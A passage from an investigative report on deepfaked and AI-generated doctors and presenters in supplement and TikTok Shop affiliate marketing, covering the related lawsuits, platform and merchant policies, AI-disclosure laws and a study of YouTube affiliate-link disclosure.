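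These are only a few cases, but complaints seem to have worked best when they came from people with an audience. TikTok rejected the university's complaint and only partly accepted the family's. A patient who spots a fake of their own doctor would probably have no more success with a complaint.

### Did Wellness Nest pay for the deepfakes?

Wellness Nest pays affiliates for sales they refer to its website. Many of the accounts that posted deepfakes linked to the site, and some of the links contained "?ref=" followed by what looked like a referral code. The company told Full Fact, "These affiliate accounts are 100% unaffiliated with Wellness Nest."

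Wellness Nest also pointed to a statement it published in July 2025, after the French newspaper 20 Minutes reported that deepfakes of prominent French people had links to the company. In it, the company said it had never used AI-generated content and that its affiliate policy strictly forbids misleading claims. It said it asks creators to take down content that breaks the policy, but that it is a small team and "cannot control or monitor affiliates around the world".

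In July the company described affiliates who go too far, but it later described accounts with no connection to it. Both statements could be true if they refer to different accounts, or if "unaffiliated" means only that the company doesn't run the accounts itself.

Full Fact could not confirm that the codes belonged to the affiliate program, that the links had led to any sales, or that anyone had received a commission. It also did not know who ran the accounts or whether a third party managed some of the affiliates. Wellness Nest did not say whether the links were part of its program, how it enforces its policy, or whether it had ever expelled an affiliate over deepfakes. Most of these questions could be resolved with ordinary business records.

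| Question | Record that would answer it | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|
| Whose code is in the link? | Affiliate sign-ups | Wellness Nest, or whoever runs its program |
| Did the link lead to sales? | Clicks and orders stored under the code | Wellness Nest, or whoever runs its program |
| Did anyone receive a commission? | Approved commissions and payouts | Wellness Nest and its payment provider |
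| Did the affiliate run the account? | The account's registration and login data, compared with the payee's details | The social media platform and Wellness Nest |

If Wellness Nest runs the program itself, it could answer the first three questions by looking up the codes. If the codes did not exist, the company would have a good defense, though the motive for the clips would be unclear. If they existed but the company had refused to pay, that would be evidence that it enforces its policy. If it had paid, it would have financed the deepfakes, whatever its policy says. Outsiders can't check this without the company's help, but the FTC can formally demand information, as it did from TruHeight.

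Affiliates most likely made the clips to earn commissions, since few other people would have a reason to deepfake a professor and attach a referral code. Full Fact also found a blog explaining how to make money from Wellness Nest with deepfakes, and asked the company about it but got no answer. Such guides circulate openly and are evidence that people expect the company to pay, but they aren't evidence that it has done so.

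The claim that a small team can't monitor affiliates around the world is weak, because a merchant's own records list the affiliates it owes money, and it can check their accounts before paying them. Legacy Learning's settlement required monthly checks of this kind. Full Fact found several of the deepfake accounts by searching for links to the Wellness Nest website, and the company could do the same.

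### Humann's lawsuit over Rosabella

In February 2026, Humann, which sells a beetroot supplement called SuperBeets, sued Ambrosia Brands, the company behind the rival brand Rosabella. 404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory That Shills Supplements* describes the court filings. Humann alleges that Ambrosia directed and influenced hundreds of TikTok Shop videos and ads that featured AI-generated doctors and made entirely unfounded claims about beetroot. In one example from June 2025, a speaker in a nurse's or surgeon's scrubs introduces a doctor in a white coat, who praises the product. Humann says "all or nearly all" of the doctors are fictitious.

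Humann argues that the false claims undermine public confidence in other beet products, including its own SuperBeets. A simpler argument would be that people who believed the fake doctors bought Rosabella instead of SuperBeets. Humann's account is less natural because videos that oversell beetroot in general might also send some buyers to SuperBeets, at least until they are disappointed.

The main dispute is over Ambrosia's role. Humann alleges that Ambrosia used a private Discord channel to coach creators in making AI-generated TikTok ads, and that the creators earned a commission when viewers bought through the links on their videos. Ambrosia responds that Humann has presented no facts plausibly showing that Ambrosia "induced or materially contributed to" what other people posted. This response challenges whether Humann has alleged enough, but does not deny that the coaching took place.

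404 Media found further evidence outside the lawsuit. Trademark filings list Luca Washenko as a cofounder of Rosabella, and in a recruitment video he appears to describe himself as "one of the lead coaches in the Rosabella server". At a creator meetup, he presented a Rolex to Harry Chang, a YouTuber who teaches people to earn commissions with AI-generated influencers, and said he was proud to be working on a brand with Chang.

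A job listing from Washenko's company, MNY Ventures, may be more damaging. The company was looking for someone to produce ten AI videos a day, or about 200 a month, following "our preset scripts and styles". Ambrosia could hardly call an employee's videos the conduct of third parties. But the company also wanted "compliant" content, the listing doesn't mention doctors, and nobody has shown that staff made any of the videos in the lawsuit.

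Rosabella had earlier told 404 Media that it did not use "any AI-generated accounts" to promote its products. When 404 Media asked about the lawsuit, a representative said the company had no active affiliate program. Washenko and Ambrosia did not respond. Several of the YouTube videos, including the one of the meetup, disappeared after 404 Media asked for comment.

As of late July 2026, 404 Media had not reported a ruling on Humann's claims, and most of the TikTok videos cited in the lawsuit were still online. TikTok had tagged some of Rosabella's avatars as AI-generated but not others that probably were, according to The Star's *An Amish avatar and an AI monk are pitching supplements* (2026).

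Separately from the beetroot claims, the US Food and Drug Administration announced a recall of a Rosabella product over drug-resistant salmonella. Marketing Magazine's *Your wife won’t recognise you* describes Pamela Wundrow, a 71-year-old retired truck driver with an autoimmune disease, who ordered from Rosabella after seeing Facebook ads about moringa. She wanted something for her joint pain, inflammation and fatigue.

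### What Rosabella's creators earned

In the recruitment video, the speaker says that Rosabella paid creators more than $400,000 in the previous month and that some individuals had made more than $300,000. Advertise Purple considers commissions of 10% to 18% typical for health products on TikTok Shop. If all of the $400,000 was commission at those rates, it corresponds to sales of $2.2 million to $4 million a month. The video was meant to attract more creators, and nobody has published the accounts behind its figures.

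Chang's figures also need some caution. He titled one video "This AI TikTok Shop Video Made Me $67,420". The TikTok clip had 1.3 million views, so he would have earned about $519 per 10,000 views, some 15 times what Elev8or's typical figures imply. 404 Media describes his income as tens of thousands of dollars in "affiliate sales". If $67,420 was the value of the products sold, a commission of 10% to 18% would have been about $6,700 to $12,100. That would still be an excellent return on a clip that costs a few dollars to make.

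In another video, Chang called health products for older people an "extremely profitable niche", especially in the US, where he said people have no free healthcare. Commissions lead creators to target the most worried customers, even if no one at the company tells them to.

### Disowned affiliates and directed ones

| | Wellness Nest | Rosabella |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors in the clips | Mostly real people, deepfaked | AI-generated and fictitious, according to Humann |
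| Where the customer buys | The company's website | TikTok Shop |
| Evidence of payment | Possible referral codes | Humann's allegations and the recruiters' own claims |
| The company's position | Forbids misleading claims but can't monitor everyone | Did not induce or contribute to the videos |
| Who objected | The people impersonated, then journalists | A competitor |

Viewers see much the same thing in both cases, but the merchants' legal positions are very different. Under the LeadClick test, a company is liable for deception that it knows about and either takes part in or has the authority to control. If Humann can prove the coaching, that would show Ambrosia took part. An investigator pursuing Wellness Nest would have to prove that the accounts belonged to affiliates and that the company knew what they were posting. The July 2025 statement is some evidence that it knew of the general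 problem before anyone deepfaked Taylor-Robinson, and Full Fact later asked it about particular links. If it has paid any of those affiliates since then, it would be hard to believe that it didn't know what they were posting.

A merchant that coaches its affiliates leaves evidence in chat logs, while one that only publishes a strict policy and pays whoever brings in orders leaves very little. Affiliates can work out what sells without the merchant's coaching, either on their own or from guides written by strangers.

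Deepfaking a real doctor gives promoters a genuine expert's name, but the doctor or a colleague may recognize the fake and complain. The Taylor-Robinson clips ended because a colleague recognized him. When the doctor is invented, nobody can report an impersonation, and viewers have no real person to check with.

The US Consumer Review Rule may not cover either kind, because its ban on fake testimonials applies to customers and celebrities. The fake Taylor-Robinson spoke as an expert about women he worked with and did not claim to have taken the probiotic. Section 5 covers false expert endorsements, but a first breach usually carries no fine, so enforcement depends more on private lawsuits.

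### Can competitors police fake doctors?

Competitors in the US usually sue over false advertising under the federal Lanham Act. They have some advantages over the FTC. A rival that loses customers to a fake doctor notices quickly, pays for its own lawyers and does not depend on the agency's priorities. If the case gets far enough, the rival can also demand internal documents. In Humann's case, these could include the Discord messages and the commission payments, records of a kind that Full Fact could not obtain from Wellness Nest.

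The competitor also doesn't have to prove much harm. In a May 2026 case between two makers of temperature-regulating mattress covers, a federal court in California found that the Lanham Act requires less injury than the state's false advertising laws do (Tushnet, 2026, *Lanham Act requires less in the way of injury from competitors*).

Recent early rulings in such cases are mixed. The clothing retailer Shein accuses its rival Temu of false advertising, partly over claims that Temu was cheaper and "way better quality". Tushnet (2026), in *Temu's "cheaper and way better quality than Shein" claims were potentially falsifiable*, reports that the court let the false advertising claims proceed. MLex, a legal news service, wrote that a final ruling against Temu over what influencers said would almost certainly make other companies rethink their social media policies. Carter (2026), in *Novo v. Zealthy*,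 dismissed a false advertising suit in July 2026 that the drugmaker Novo Nordisk had brought against the telehealth company Zealthy. Neither case was about AI-generated doctors, so they show little about Humann's chances except that judges let some of these claims proceed.

A merchant that only fails to enforce its policy is harder to hold liable. In a case over car service contracts in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, the owner of the CarShield brand alleges that a rival's agreements forbid its agents to advertise falsely but that the rival does nothing to enforce them. A competitor of Wellness Nest would have to make much the same argument.

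Competitors can sue the creators too. In January 2026, the Chinese maker of the Meowant self-cleaning litter box and its US distributor sued a rival, PetPivot, and several TikTok creators over an alleged campaign of deceptive videos, according to KJK's *TikTok Shop’s First Major Review War* (2026). Anonymous affiliates are as hard for companies to find as they are for the FTC. The plaintiffs did not know who ran one of the accounts, so they listed that person as "Doe 1".

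A lawsuit is a slow way to stop these videos. The doctor in the white coat appeared in June 2025, Humann sued eight months later, and five months after that the videos were still bringing in orders, or could. If Rosabella's sales had stayed at $2.2 million to $4 million a month, it would have sold $11 million to $20 million of products between the lawsuit and late July. Even if Humann won, the ruling would bind only Ambrosia. Washenko had sold caffeine vapes on TikTok before Rosabella, and the creators could promote another brand the next day.

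Competitors also sue to protect their own sales rather than consumers, and can drop the case once the defendant offers acceptable terms. Supplement makers may hesitate to sue because a defendant can respond by challenging their health claims. Lawsuits are most likely where a large, established brand sells the same product as the company using fake doctors. A small brand with an unusual product, or an affiliate who promotes a different supplement every week, faces little risk of being sued.

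A complaint to the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body, is cheaper. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Stay Advised* (2025) describes one from the cosmetics company Charlotte Tilbury about a TikTok video in which an influencer showed Charlotte Tilbury's makeup setting spray wiping off more easily than a competitor's. The influencer had no formal contract with the competitor but received free products from it. The Division held that their longstanding relationship made the competitor responsible for the claims. A commission on every sale is a closer tie than free makeup, so by this reasoning a merchant could not easily deny responsibility for its affiliates' claims.

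The Division has taken an interest in synthetic spokespeople. *When the influencer isn't real* (Stern, 2026) reports that its vice president, Phyllis Marcus, was among the experts who warned supplement brands about AI-generated doctors in August 2026. But the process depends on advertisers' cooperation, and a brand that builds its sales on invented doctors has less reason to take part than a company that cares about its standing in the industry.

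People whose faces appear in deepfakes can also try suing the platform that ran the ads. In August 2026, a federal judge allowed Mike Huckabee, the former governor of Arkansas, to proceed with a lawsuit against Meta over Facebook ads that made it seem he endorsed CBD gummies, according to MediaPost's *Meta Must Face Huckabee Suit Over Fake CBD Endorsements* (2026). Meta can afford to pay and can remove the ads. Taylor-Robinson might have a similar claim, though few academics would want to spend years suing a platform. Nobody can bring such a case on behalf of a doctor who never existed, so that leaves competitors like Humann and the buyers, most of whom have lost only the price of a bottle.

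## AI presenters on TikTok Shop: labels and withheld commissions

TikTok could have cut off the money behind Rosabella's AI doctors without going to court, because it hosted the videos, processed the orders and paid the creators' commissions. But it also gives sellers software that generates presenters, and it charges fees on their sales. In 2026 TikTok allowed AI videos if they were labeled, while the appliance maker SharkNinja refused to pay commissions on them.

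### One company holds the clip, the order and the payout

A viewer who taps the product link in a TikTok Shop clip pays inside the app, so TikTok controls the flow of money, as NPR's *TikTok Shop is taking on Amazon* (2024) pointed out. TikTok can see the sale in its own records, while Awin has to infer one from a cookie and a script on the merchant's website. Full Fact could not find out whether the codes in the Wellness Nest deepfakes had earned anybody a commission. For a TikTok Shop clip, TikTok could check this by looking up the clip, the orders, the affiliate and the payment.

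TikTok normally releases a commission 15 days after delivery and can extend that to 31 days for extra checks, according to PPC Land's account of the June 2026 creator enforcement policy. If TikTok decides that a creator has broken its rules, it can freeze all the commissions in the account. The creator then has 30 days to file a single appeal and must supply the evidence. If the appeal fails, TikTok may keep the money.

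This is the strong version of the penalty in the first section's calculation, where a 2.3% chance of detection per clip was enough to make 100 fabricated clips unprofitable. TikTok weakens it by paying quickly, since its 15-day wait is less than half the 37 days Awin recommends to a shop with 30-day returns.

The number of people TikTok has to police has also grown quickly. Go Fish Digital (2026), a marketing agency that The Wall Street Journal consulted for a July 2026 report on TikTok Shop, puts the number of affiliates at roughly 11.3 million, up from 2.3 million in 2024. It cites a forecast from the research firm eMarketer that US sales will rise 48% this year to $23.41 billion. Even if affiliates referred all of those sales, the 13% average commission reported earlier would come to about $270 per affiliate for the year. For most of them this is a side job that doesn't justify making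 an expensive clip.

### TikTok's video generator and automated ads

TikTok's AI Video Maker automatically generates clips with product links for sellers. According to the trade site Social Media Today, a version for clothing turns still photographs into video with a voiceover and music. A related feature writes a script from the product details and speaks it in a synthetic copy of the seller's voice, with matching lip movements. *TikTok Shop AI estimates extra orders per listing fix* (Rijo, November 2026) reported that US sellers could get AI-made videos and photos in minutes.

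TikTok's advertising system, GMV Max, then decides which clips to show. (GMV is gross merchandise value, the total value of the products sold.) TikTok introduced the system in the US in October 2024 and a year later made it the only way to buy ads for TikTok Shop products. Sellers set a budget and a target return, and the system chooses the audience, placement and clip, according to the marketing news site The Keyword. It uses material including affiliates' videos, images from the seller's catalog and AI clips from TikTok's own generator, Symphony. TikTok's *About Product GMV Max* (2026) explains that the system creates and pauses ads automatically and picks the most successful clips.

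So a human affiliate's demonstration and an AI presenter compete for the same advertising money, which an automated system allocates according to sales. That description doesn't mention any check on whether the presenter has touched the product. The affiliate with 75 AI clips in the first section used trial and error to find which claims brought in orders. GMV Max does that testing for the seller, and TikTok's *GMV Max* (2026) advertises a new screen that shows sellers which clips and creators are selling the most.

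A change that TikTok was testing in May 2026 could further favor clips that sellers generate over affiliates' clips. The new formula for a seller's return subtracts costs such as platform fees and affiliates' commissions. Suppose a $40 product sells once for every $10 of advertising, whichever clip is running. Counting only sales, both clips return $4 per advertising dollar. If the affiliate earns 15%, the affiliate's clip would return $3.40 under the new formula, while the seller's would still return $4. The affiliate would have to sell about 18% more per advertising dollar to match it. This is fair accounting from the seller's point of view, since the commission is a real cost, but it counts the money paid to a person for testing a product against that person's clip.

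Merchants too have complained to The Information that the system gave them less control over which videos promoted their products, and that TikTok was requiring them to use it to take part in its Black Friday sale (Gehan, *TikTok Shop’s New Ad Policy Risks Alienating Merchants*).

### What TikTok requires of an AI clip

TikTok tightened its rules on AI over the summer of 2026. Its May 22 content policy only "encouraged" creators to label content that was fully or mostly AI-made, according to PPC Land. By mid-July, it allowed fully AI-generated clips only if the creator added an on-screen disclosure and avoided false claims, according to the summary of the Journal's report in *TikTok Shop is filling with AI-generated product videos and avatars* (Drecksler, 2026). BeBold Digital's *AI Videos Are Flooding TikTok Shop* gives two examples of what the newer policy forbids: a beauty filter that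 exaggerates a skincare product's instant results, and a clone of an influencer's voice giving an endorsement the influencer never gave.

Since July 21, advertisers have also had to label realistic AI content in paid ads, including synthetic voices and backgrounds. Stellar Search's *TikTok's AI ad disclosure rules are live* (2026) lists the penalties as a warning, a seven-day posting restriction, a 30-day suspension and a permanent ban.

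Another set of rules seems to conflict with the AI Video Maker. PPC Land (2026) reported that TikTok Shop's quality requirements, published in May, ban AI voices from livestreams and expect recorded clips to come from a real-world environment, with camera movement and visible people. A clip that software assembled from product photographs has no real-world environment. TikTok presumably doesn't apply that rule literally to its own tool, so affiliates have to guess when it will apply the rule to the tools they use.

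Posting limits may matter more than any of this, because AI clips make money through volume. In January 2026, TikTok Shop began restricting creators who post five or more "non-interactive" videos in a week. A restriction typically lasts seven days, during which a creator can publish at most seven videos with product links. At that rate, an affiliate would need almost 11 weeks to post 75 clips. In May, TikTok added daily limits for all US sellers and creators. Affiliates can get around the limits by opening more accounts. TikTok prohibits this as manipulation, but has to detect the extra accounts to enforce the rule.

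### Are AI presenters taking affiliates' sales?

Creators who film real demonstrations told the Journal that AI clips were taking advertising money and sales from them, and Business Insider reported something similar a few days later. The most detailed retelling is in Chinese, 凤凰网科技's *社交媒体带货博主注意了* (2026). According to that account, people who make shoppable clips as a side job are the most exposed, because their videos follow set formulas about price cuts and limited-time offers. Influencers with loyal followers are less exposed.

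At shopping peaks such as Black Friday, TikTok has carried about 10 million shoppable videos. Fabian Ouwehand, founder of the social commerce company Socialscale.ai, compared such clips to roadside billboards that flash past. Some brands now use AI to make several versions of a creator's successful video. Others publish hundreds of AI clips a month, which saves them from paying creators or sending samples, as YPulse's *TikTok Shop is inundated with AI-generated products and influencers* (2026) also notes. An employee said AI content had become a hot topic inside TikTok Shop.

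There is only thin evidence that AI clips sell. Business Insider saw a screenshot from the affiliate account of one AI video maker who had brought in tens of thousands of dollars in sales. eMarketer's *AI reshapes TikTok Shop’s affiliate playbook* reports that 40% of creators in an Adobe survey said AI-assisted content consistently performed better, but those creators were using AI to help with their videos. An executive at the social commerce company Third said his team tests ideas with AI tools, then gives the ones that work to human creators, who usually do better with them. If he is right, AI has replaced people mainly in low-cost testing, where most side-job affiliates were earning.

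None of these reports measures how much income affiliates have lost, or how much of the loss AI caused. The number of affiliates has grown almost fivefold in two years, which would shrink the average affiliate's share even if every new affiliate were human and honest.

Business Insider described AI clips in which synthetic people used pressure washers, blowtorches and pet brushes that finished the job within seconds, which is physically impossible. Viewers questioned such clips in the comments even when there was no label, but they may not recognize AI clips that look plausible.

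### SharkNinja's ban

SharkNinja sells vacuum cleaners, blenders and other appliances well suited to demonstrations. In a memo obtained by the Journal, it warned its affiliates that they would lose their commissions if they promoted its products with AI-generated content. Neil Shah, its chief commercial officer, told the Journal that such content could be inauthentic and misleading, and that the company wanted "real consumers seeing real products being used by real people".

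Withholding the commission targets the affiliate's reason for making the clip. SharkNinja can do this without going to court, even when it doesn't know the affiliate's name or country. Recognizing an AI clip is difficult, but a merchant has advantages over the platforms that struggle with written reviews.

TikTok shows sellers which clips bring in the most orders, so SharkNinja could review only those, as the FTC's order made Legacy Learning do with its top 50 affiliates. A clip that sold nothing earns no commission and can wait. SharkNinja's staff also know what its blenders look like and would notice a button in the wrong place. Most importantly, the company can ask for proof. Someone who filmed a blender has it, or had it recently, and can show the original footage or hold the machine up in a live call. An honest reviewer accused of using a chatbot has no similar proof to offer. These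 checks take staff time, but SharkNinja would need them only for clips that had already earned enough to be worth checking.

Collecting the forfeited commission may be harder. TikTok calculates and pays the commission, and its rules allow labeled AI clips that make no false claims. SharkNinja's ban is stricter, so the company needs either TikTok's cooperation or terms that affiliates have agreed to. Cutting an unwelcome creator's rate doesn't take effect immediately if the creator is already promoting the product, according to Allymatic's *Commission Doesn't Reset Overnight, and Samples Can't Stay Ad Hoc*.

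The ban also gives affiliates a reason to hide their use of AI. TikTok tells them to label AI clips, but under SharkNinja's memo, the label is a reason not to pay. Take the clip from the first section, which costs $2 and earns $20. An affiliate who labels it loses the commission and is $2 down, while one who hides the AI still comes out ahead on average even if SharkNinja catches half of such clips. The ban will therefore probably remove most of the labeled AI clips first. It won't do much to deter unlabeled ones unless affiliates who are caught lose more than one clip's commission, for instance because TikTok freezes their accounts for omitting the label.

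SharkNinja also has to decide which uses of AI count. A survey by the music company Epidemic Sound found that 30% of creators in the US and UK hand content creation over to AI entirely, while 46% use it to enhance their content. A rule against synthetic presenters is easy to explain, but a rule against any use of AI would also catch someone who used it to clean up the sound on a genuine demonstration.

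### Brands that let anyone promote their products

On TikTok's open plan, any creator can promote a product for a commission without the brand's approval. Lauren Lyster, the head of social media at Go Fish Digital, told the Journal that a brand can instead use a targeted plan, in which it vets and invites each creator, and can switch off the feature that automatically turns successful posts into ads. The brand still can't stop people from making AI content about its products. Lyster thinks a brand that wants more control will get less speed and scale.

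eMarketer expects brands to allow some AI material because visibility on TikTok depends more on the volume of content than on its quality. But eMarketer may underrate SharkNinja's position, since a famous brand has more to lose from a fake demonstration and can find willing human creators. An unknown brand on the open plan, by contrast, may get most of its sales from clips it has never seen.

Brands do have a reason to check what their affiliates post. When an affiliate makes an unsupported health claim, TikTok penalizes the seller's account and not the affiliate's, according to PPC Land. That puts the risk on the company, which has the most to lose and can choose its affiliates, but an affiliate who invents a claim should be penalized too.

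Withholding commissions has no effect on a brand that generates its own presenters, because the brand owes no commission on those clips. Only TikTok, a regulator or a competitor can act against it.

### Who has to label an AI presenter

New York was the first US state to require labels on AI-generated people in advertising. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025, and it took effect on June 9, 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) covers "synthetic performers", meaning digital creations intended to give the impression of a human performer who isn't recognizable as any real person. A business that produces an advertisement must "conspicuously disclose" such a performer if it has "actual knowledge" that one appears. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. According to McDermott's *New York’s synthetic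 performer disclosure law*, private individuals apparently can't sue, so the state attorney general would probably enforce the law.

Huamani (2026), in *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'*, reported for the Associated Press that the law's strongest supporter was SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, and that its opponents included the American Association of Advertising Agencies, which warned of uncertainty for advertisers. The law's origin in a dispute about actors' jobs helps explain its scope. It exempts audio ads and AI translation of a human performer. It requires a label for an invented doctor but doesn't cover deepfakes of identifiable people, such as a real professor, which fall under other New York laws.

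Neumann (2026) notes in *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law* that the law doesn't define "conspicuously" and leaves unclear whether a synthetic hand holding a product counts as a performer. Neumann adds that the law's mention of any "software algorithm" could cover ordinary computer animation. As of August 2026, no major lawsuit had tested these points.

Affiliates may be the biggest gap. The duty falls on someone "engaged in the business of dealing in any property or service" who creates an advertisement for it. A merchant that uses the AI Video Maker to advertise its own blender clearly qualifies. When an affiliate makes the clip instead, the affiliate doesn't sell the blender, and the merchant didn't create the clip and may never have seen it. TikTok, as the medium, is exempt. A court might decide that an affiliate deals in a service, namely promotion, but the text would fit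 better if the ad were for that service. Because the duty also requires knowledge, a merchant benefits from not checking its affiliates' clips, as it does under the LeadClick test.

The European Union's AI Act contains a broader duty, which Loeb & Loeb's *AI-Generated Advertising* (2026) dates to August 2, 2026.

| Rule | What needs a label | In force since | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
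| New York law | Invented people who look real | June 9, 2026 | Deepfakes of identifiable people, audio ads |
| TikTok's ad policy | Realistic AI images, voices and presenters | July 21, 2026 | Obviously stylized animation |
| EU AI Act | Realistic AI content resembling real people, objects, places or events | August 2, 2026 | Content that nobody would take for authentic |

The EU rule can apply to a foreign advertiser if it is reasonably foreseeable that the ad will reach people in the EU. It is debatable whether a presenter who looks like nobody in particular "resembles" a real person, but this may hardly matter for product clips, because an AI-generated picture of a real blender resembles a real object. The law firm also warns that consumers must be able to see the disclosure, so an advertiser can't rely only on metadata or on a label the platform adds.

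### How labels work in practice

TikTok adds some AI labels itself. In May 2024, it started using Content Credentials, a technology that attaches data about a file's origin so that platforms can recognize AI content automatically (Fortune, 2024). This works only if the generating tool attaches the data and the data survives until upload. A screen recording of the clip would normally lose it. When the data is missing, TikTok has to detect the AI some other way or trust the person posting, who has a reason not to disclose it. These limits are consistent with the labeling of Rosabella's avatars, only some of which were tagged as AI.

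Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found rampant violations of TikTok's labeling policy for paid promotion, which, like the AI label, relies on creators to label their own videos. It examined more than half a dozen campaigns, with over 2 billion views in total, in which companies paid people to open new accounts and post videos in bulk. In a campaign for Tea, a dating safety app, at least a dozen accounts existed only to promote the app, and none of those Indicator reviewed used the label. After Indicator flagged more than 60 accounts to TikTok, most or all of the content disappeared from several of them. AI labels may be used a little more consistently because software can sometimes apply them, but creators have the same motive to leave them off.

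It is unclear how much a label reduces sales. In experiments by Knight and colleagues, readers thought less of a review when told that AI had written it, which suggests some loss of trust. Stellar Search sees early signs that labels don't hurt an ad's results much, but it gives no figures and advises advertisers to run their own tests. Both could be true, since people may think less of a video and buy the product anyway.

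A policy that relies on labels has a problem whether or not they reduce sales. A label that doesn't reduce sales hasn't changed many purchases, and affiliates will want to avoid one that does. Suppose a label would cut the $20 clip's sales by a fifth, or $4. A $5,000 penalty in New York outweighs that loss if the chance of paying it is above 0.08%, or one clip in 1,250. A state with enough investigators could easily exceed that rate, assuming the law covers affiliates at all.

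### An honest label on a false claim

The National Advertising Division's vice president said that an avatar "by its very nature cannot have used a product", according to MediaPost's *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice* (2026). Labeling the avatar as AI doesn't correct the false claim that it used the product, so a label wouldn't normally make a fake testimonial comply with the Consumer Review Rule.

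Loeb & Loeb makes the same argument about the law. If a clip looks exactly like the videos real customers film in their cars, viewers may believe that a real customer had the experience, even with a small AI notice at the bottom of the screen. The firm would not be surprised if the FTC decided that the notice did not cure the deception. No case directly addresses this, but the FTC's case over Google's radio testimonials comes close.

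Product demonstrations raise the same problem even without a presenter. In *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive*, a 1965 Supreme Court case, a commercial appeared to show a shaving cream softening sandpaper, but the surface was a prop. The National Advertising Division has objected to mascara ads whose models wore lash inserts, because shoppers took the lashes as evidence of what the mascara could do. A video of an AI-generated driveway coming clean in five seconds still makes a claim about the pressure washer, even if it is labeled "AI-generated."

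| Clip | What an AI label tells the viewer | What the viewer may still wrongly believe |
|---|---|---|
| AI presenter lists a blender's real features | She is artificial | Nothing |
| AI presenter says she has used it for a year | She is artificial | That a customer had this experience |
| AI footage of a pressure washer | The footage is generated | That the washer cleans that fast |
| Real person tells an invented story | No AI label applies | The whole story |

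The cases in the second and fourth rows both occurred on TikTok. In *Scammers seem to be using deepfake and AI-generated influencers on TikTok*, Little (2025) found an apparently AI-generated woman presented variously as a doctor, a former Victoria's Secret model and the wife of Korea's best-paid plastic surgeon. She testified that batana oil had helped her hair grow, a claim no research supports. An accurate AI label would have revealed that her biography was invented, but not that the hair claim lacked evidence. All the accounts were gone within a week of Little's article.

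The campaign for Tea used a real woman. Over about eight months she repeatedly announced that she was leaving her unfaithful husband "tomorrow", and her account drew more than 60 million views. Indicator identified her as a professional creator whose portfolio features the same man, and the two still seem to be together. Her videos needed a paid-promotion label, but an AI label would not have applied. SharkNinja's memo wouldn't have stopped her either, because a real affiliate can film herself with a real blender and lie about it.

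## Do affiliates disclose their commissions? Two million YouTube videos

Since 2009, the FTC has told people who endorse products online to disclose their ties to sellers. The rules on labeling AI presenters are new, but they also rely on affiliates to volunteer something that might reduce their sales, so compliance with the FTC's rule gives some idea of what to expect. Sun and colleagues checked 2 million YouTube videos from about 540,000 channels. Of the English-language videos with affiliate links, 12.2% clearly met the FTC's standard and 54.2% disclosed nothing.

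### What counts as a disclosure

Under the Endorsement Guides, a disclosure must be "clear and conspicuous", which the FTC defines as difficult to miss and easy for ordinary consumers to understand. The disclosure should be spoken if the endorsement is spoken, and visible if the endorsement is visible. Online, it should also be unavoidable, so a disclosure that appears only after a click on "more" fails if people can see the endorsement without clicking.

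FTC staff suggest that affiliates use wording such as "I get commissions for purchases made through links in this post." They don't accept "affiliate link" on its own, because people may not know it means the person who posted the link gets paid. "Paid link" right next to the link should be enough.

A YouTuber who reviews products and links to them in the description should disclose the commission in both the video and the description. Staff also warn against relying on a platform's built-in disclosure tool, because the influencer and the brand remain responsible if viewers miss the label.

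The FTC can require an ad to disclose a commission even when it wouldn't have to disclose an ordinary fee. In one example in the Guides, a doctor praises an anti-snoring product in a television ad. The ad doesn't have to mention a reasonable fee, because viewers would expect the doctor to be paid, but it must disclose a percentage of sales, which they wouldn't expect.

Affiliates who hide a commission normally face no fine for a first offense unless they have already received a formal FTC notice about endorsement practices. FTC staff say the commission usually focuses on advertisers and their ad agencies, but might act against an individual who keeps hiding a connection despite warnings.

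### Following two million videos' links

Outsiders usually can't tell whether a post is paid. *Brands on notice as Aussies demand influencer ad disclosure* (Kelly, 2026) describes a complaint about an Australian influencer who posted about a fashion label after attending its show. The complainant assumed the influencer had received money or free clothes, but the label said it had not paid her for the post. Affiliate marketing is easier to study because a referral link has to identify the person who earns the commission.

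Sun and colleagues collected videos uploaded between January 2015 and December 2024. About 1.88 million came from links posted on Reddit, and the rest came from a random sample, YouTube's Trending page and its Shopping tab. The videos contained 4.13 million different links.

Some links are easy to classify. An Amazon referral link often contains "tag=" followed by the affiliate's ID. Links that matched patterns like this one or led to creators' own social media profiles made up 29% of the total. Many of the others used shortened addresses, which hide the affiliate's code until somebody clicks.

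For those links, the researchers had software click each one in a real browser and record every redirect on the way to the final page, including the data passed between sites. Referral links leave a distinctive trail because some server along the way has to record who sent the customer. A classifier trained on these trails had an F1-score of 93% to 96% on links it had not been trained on. Earlier methods that only looked for known patterns scored 19% to 23% on the same test.

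The method found affiliate links in 146,800 videos, or 7.35% of the total. These videos had about five affiliate links each, and 51.8% of them linked to Amazon's program.

### How the researchers graded the disclosures

Sun and colleagues graded only the 139,900 affiliate videos with English text. They checked whether the text explained that the creator earns money and whether a viewer could tell which links it referred to. They labeled 2,000 text segments by hand and used them to train classifiers to grade the rest.

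| What viewers can learn from the text | Share of affiliate videos | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The creator earns money, and from which links | 12.2% | Clearly compliant |
| The creator earns money, but not from which links | 9.3% | Possibly compliant |
| A vague hint, such as "support me by clicking below" | 9.3% | Possibly compliant |
| "Affiliate link" or similar, with no mention of payment | 15.0% | Non-compliant |
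| Nothing | 54.2% | Non-compliant |

The 69.2% of videos that failed therefore fall into two groups. Creators who wrote "affiliate link" were presumably trying to comply and could fix the problem with one better sentence. The other group, about 76,000 videos, had no disclosure.

Clear compliance was low in every category of video, ranging from 2.9% in comedy to 20.3% in science and technology. Product reviewers are more likely to use affiliate links and more likely to disclose them, perhaps because they know the rules better. Gaming, music and entertainment made up more than half of the sample, so a sample with more product reviews would have shown somewhat higher compliance.

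The videos that reach the most people are among the least likely to disclose a commission properly. After 2018, clear compliance was 10.8% for channels with more than a million subscribers, 17.1% for channels with 100,000 to a million, and 14.8% for smaller ones. Between August 2020 and December 2023, 5.0% of videos from the Trending page, which YouTube's own systems promoted, clearly complied, compared with 13.6% of videos from Reddit and the random sample.

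### What went with better disclosure

The study compared three possible influences on creators: the FTC, the affiliate programs and YouTube itself.

| Comparison | Clearly compliant, in percentage points | Non-compliant, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
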